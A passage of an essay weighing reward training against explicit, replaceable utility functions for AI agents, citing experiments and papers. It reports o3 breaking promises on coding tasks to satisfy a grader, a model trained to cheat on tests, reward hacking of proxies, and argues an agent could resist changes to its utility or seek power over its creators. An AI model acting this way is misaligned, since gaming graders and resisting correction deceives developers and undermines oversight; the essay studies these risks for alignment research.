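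They trained two copies of the same model version, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The documents described what each party wants but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

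| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The design needs opposed beliefs because, if the researchers had changed only the belief about the grader, a well-meaning model might have inferred that users want the same thing. To check the method, they trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. They also tested trivial matters such as quotation marks. o3's tendency to side with the grader rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though how strongly depended on the evaluation. The average shift towards the grader was 86 points in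 a different model deliberately trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

The late o3 result, taken literally, counts against the premise that reward-trained agents don't pursue their reward. The model acted on its estimate of the grader's criteria when the developer wanted something else, which is no better for the owner than a maze agent that seeks crosses. But the result doesn't show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the model was completing a task and never had to choose between the task and the reward. The argument depends on a slightly different premise, that reward training does not reliably instil the goal the trainers intended, and both experiments support it.

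The unreliability may be temporary. Brown and Young also predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals, using a handful of variables, and the predictions hold for kinds of training sequence not used for fitting. If something similar worked for large models, trainers could choose a sequence that instils the right goal. So far they have shown this only for small networks in 8 × 8 mazes. Højmark and colleagues also raise the concern that correcting a model that follows its grader may teach it only what graders reward in the corrected situation.

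### Agents with a slot for the goal

A route planner in a car already combines a map and a search procedure with an explicit, replaceable utility that scores each route. When the driver switches from "fastest" to "avoid tolls", only the utility changes, and the planner finds routes for the new goal without retraining. Chess programs that search for moves have a similar design. Their utility assigns 1, ½ or 0 to a complete game, and it is a utility over histories because repeated positions can lead to a draw.

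Wyeth and Hutter wanted the same separation for a universal agent. They argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would probably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose, so it is reasonable to look for agents whose final goals are a parameter. In their utility-based AIXI, changing the goal requires changing only u. The mathematics doesn't determine which u to choose, and Wyeth has cautioned that a safe and useful u will not be easy to write down.

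Unlike AIXI, a capable agent that runs on a real computer will need learned parts. There are far too many possible plans to examine one by one, so a trained network will probably have to generate the candidates. The agent can then choose only among those candidates, and the network may have acquired its own goals in training. The agent can still use its explicit utility function to reject the worst candidates, which a purely trained policy can't do, but it can't choose good plans that the network never generates.

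The argument also assumes that the utility function can be replaced, which is a stronger premise than it looks. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function will give up a good deal to prevent a change to that function. The route planner doesn't resist because its map contains roads but not its own settings. An agent whose world model includes its owner, the office and the off switch can foresee the replacement and plan to prevent it. The owner could make the change while the agent is off, or limit how far ahead it plans, but an agent with a long horizon might anticipate those measures too. The premise is therefore nearly true by definition for a planner in a narrow domain, but nobody has shown it for a general one.

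### How wrong can the function be?

Most of the doubt about the argument concerns the last premise. People often say that a powerful optimiser will turn any small error in its goal into a disaster. For one kind of small error this is false. Suppose the written utility Ũ never differs from the intended utility U by more than ε on any history. Let π̃ be the best policy under Ũ and π\* the best under U, and write J̃ and J for the two expected scores. Then

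J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − ε ≥ J̃(π\*) − ε ≥ J(π\*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because an average of errors that are each at most ε is also at most ε. The middle step holds because π̃ is best under Ũ. The owner therefore loses at most 2ε, however good the planner is.

Small errors in the written utility can still mislead a robot. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the true expected value, and shows that hardly any useful proxy passes this test when the agent may randomise freely. Suppose the true utility of a plant thriving, surviving or dying is 1, 0.5 or 0, and the written utility is 1, 0.6 or 0. Both functions rank the three outcomes alike. A treatment that makes the plant thrive with probability 0.55 and otherwise kills it has an expected utility of 0.55 under either function.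 A robot that switches from this treatment to certain survival raises the written utility to 0.6 but lowers the true utility to 0.5. The loss is only 0.05, well within the bound of 2ε = 0.2, so hackability in this sense need not be serious by itself.

The serious case is a function that is accurate nearly everywhere and badly wrong somewhere. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but gets a higher score than any honest plan. A planner that examines many independent plans and keeps the best will run into the error as follows:

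| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a worthless plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The utility function is the same in every row. Testing it on typical plans would hardly help. If an owner checks 10,000 random plans and finds no mistake, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%, but that still allows nearly 3,000 bad plans among ten million.

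Many such errors come from writing down a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. An owner might give a robot a reward of 1 for a healthy plant and 0.1 for filling the watering can, because watering requires it. If the robot can fill and empty the can twenty times a day, it gets 2 from the can alone, so when there isn't time for both, it gets more reward by refilling the can than by keeping the plant healthy.

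An explicit utility may not improve on training here. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the combination of a proxy objective and a capable model, and suggests that better exploration or credit assignment probably won't remove it. An agent that plans with a proxy has the same combination.

Planning is worse than using a trained policy in one respect. A trained policy repeats the sort of behaviour that training reinforced, so it may never carry out a worthless plan that scores well if that plan never came up in training. A planner searches again each time it acts, so it can find such a plan as soon as it is deployed. But a planner's owner can use the function to score any imagined history before the agent acts, and can correct the function when a score looks absurd. A trained policy has no separate part that the owner could examine in this way.

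### Utilities that nobody wrote

In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Beren Millidge doubts that anyone could write the utility function by hand. His example is an agent that should maximise the number of paperclips in every region it could ever reach. The function could take as input either the agent's observations or its model of the world. If it takes observations, the designer has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like to the agent. The agent will also have an incentive to keep its paperclips in view, since those out of sight don't count, and a new camera may break the function. If it takes the agent's world model, the designer has to understand in advance how a much more capable future system will represent paperclips, and hope that the system never reorganises its concepts.

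The complaint about staring applies to a utility function over the current observation, but a utility function over histories can take account of paperclips that the agent saw yesterday and has no reason to think missing. The agent's model still poses the same difficulty as it did for the diamond robot. Millidge admits that he cannot prove such a function impossible to write. He makes an exception for games like chess and Go, where the rules fix both the winning condition and the terms in which to state it. Even there, programs rarely search to the end of the game. Deep Blue scored unfinished games with a hand-written formula, and AlphaGo used a learned estimate.

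Millidge therefore expects capable agents to have learned utilities. People supply scored examples, and a network with parameters θ learns a function u_θ that scores new cases. The function's size is no obstacle, since trainers already use judge models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The owner can also correct the function later by adding examples.

He is fairly hopeful about the utility function's errors. He argues that if the utility function and the rest of the agent use the same kind of network, they should generalise about equally well. An agent that sought high utility in situations far from the examples would be optimising for noise, and its behaviour would become incoherent before it could competently pursue some alien goal. The quality of its utility function would therefore limit its power. He also suggests that the agent should learn how uncertain its scores are. It would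 then be close to indifferent between actions in very unfamiliar situations, which he considers almost certainly safe.

The first hope depends on the pattern of the errors. If they are scattered at random, the agent may flail, but a broad, simple error gives the planner a stable target to maximise. For example, a learned utility that scores the camera's picture instead of the diamond would produce an agent that is good at covering cameras. Relying on the network's uncertainty requires it to detect inputs unlike its training examples, which is hard to learn from those examples alone. And an indifferent agent is safe only if most of the actions open to it are harmless.

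Learning the utility also brings back much of the difficulty that specifying it directly was supposed to avoid. The examples may fit both the intended goal and a proxy, just as the training mazes did. The planner then exploits errors in u_θ, much as models in training come to exploit their graders. A useful but smaller advantage remains, because the goal is in one replaceable part that the owner can test separately from the agent's skills. The premise that people can supply a good enough function holds for games and route planning, but nobody has shown how to keep the function's worst errors small for open-ended tasks. Accuracy on typical cases does not establish that they are small.

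### Knowing the moves, or the outcome

Some people prefer rewards for practical reasons. *Utility versus Reward function* suggests that utilities are most useful to a designer who knows the ideal outcome and needs an agent to reach it. Rewards suit a designer who knows the best next move but not the ideal outcome. For example, a gardener may know to water a plant whenever the soil is dry without knowing how the plant should look in five years.

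Rewarding good moves is sound if those moves are the best ones in every situation the agent will meet. If they are only usually good, the reward gives the agent a reason to make them even when they don't serve the designer's goal. Rewarding moves is still compatible with using a utility function, because over a fixed number of steps the rewards add up to a utility over histories, which a planner could use.

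David Silver and colleagues made a much bolder case for reward in *Reward is enough* (2021). Its central hypothesis is that maximising reward can produce all the abilities that make up intelligence. According to Tan and colleagues, advocates of this position hold that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as reward maximisation. Tan and colleagues reply that this requires states that contain everything relevant from the past. They also cite Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022), who recommend using a list of numbers instead of a single number, so that different values need not share a scale. If one plan scores 3 for the plant and 1 for the floor, and another scores 2 and 5, the scores alone don't determine which plan is better.

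The objection that a single number is not enough applies equally to an ordinary utility function, so it gives no reason to prefer utilities to rewards. Silver and colleagues may well be right that reward training can produce a very able agent, but the argument for explicit utility concerns what that agent will use its abilities for.

### Whose beliefs?

Abram Demski denies that an agent with exactly the right utility function is thereby aligned with its owner. The agent also needs probabilities, and in *Policy Alignment* he proposes that these should be the human's as well. On evidence e, the robot should choose the action a with the highest value of

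Σ P_H(s | the robot does a on evidence e) · U_H(s), summed over possible worlds s,

where P_H and U_H are the human's probabilities and utilities. A value learner in Demski's sense uses U_H with its own probabilities.

Suppose a plan has utility 10 if it works and −10 if it fails. The robot thinks it will work with probability 0.9, and its owners think 0.2. A value-learning robot calculates an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and carries out the plan. A policy-aligned robot uses the owners' probability, gets 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, and doesn't. If there is no time to settle who is right, Demski thinks the robot should do what its owners would want.

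Another of his reasons for keeping beliefs and values together is that a person's choices cannot fully separate them. A 10% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of losing 2 both contribute −1 to an expected value. An observer who sees someone ignore a danger can't tell whether the person thinks it unlikely or doesn't much mind it, but policy alignment requires only the combination of belief and value.

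The obvious worry is that human beliefs are often bad. A commenter on the essay imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers and asks why it shouldn't buy a ticket, even if its owner would object. Demski answers that an owner who trusts the AI about lotteries already approves of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, while an owner who doesn't trust it has no reason to want the purchase. Likewise, people who trust a learning algorithm more than themselves would want the robot to use the algorithm's results. Demski concedes that human beliefs are probably inconsistent, so the robot would have to work out which parts to correct. A full policy may also be too large for any person to judge.

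His proposal is compatible with an explicit utility if the owner also specifies beliefs. The diamond robot that refused to use the bank shows why this could help. Its utility was based on the designer's estimate of how likely a prank was, but the robot planned with a different estimate. Under policy alignment, both estimates would come from the designer. This would remove the inconsistency, but the robot would also adopt any mistaken beliefs the designer had about pranksters.

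### Doubts about preferences as the target

Tan and colleagues go further and question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy anyone's preferences. A utility function ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People build their preferences from concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, and an agent without those reasons has little basis for judging a new kind of case. Preferences also change over time and with context. Tan and colleagues say that a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. A utility function contains only the result of the weighing.

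"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standard of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. It also denies that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and argues that people can build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only locally.

Tan and colleagues' view is partly compatible with an explicit utility. Trainers who use a rubric already turn a standard into scores for transcripts, and Tan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as route planning, in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They would object to a single complete function for an assistant that takes part in all of someone's life. A better method of learning that function would not answer their objection, because they think the person's values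 do not determine such a function.

Turner makes the best-known case for distrusting reward training, but he also recommends that researchers stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and work instead on how training shapes an agent's thinking. Someone who accepts everything he says about reward can still want an explicit utility function, but they have to be more optimistic than he is that people can find one worth maximising. Millidge's view is easier to combine with the argument for specifying utility directly, since a learned utility function can still be explicit and replaceable. His view conflicts only with the hope of writing the function by hand for tasks much less well defined than a board game.
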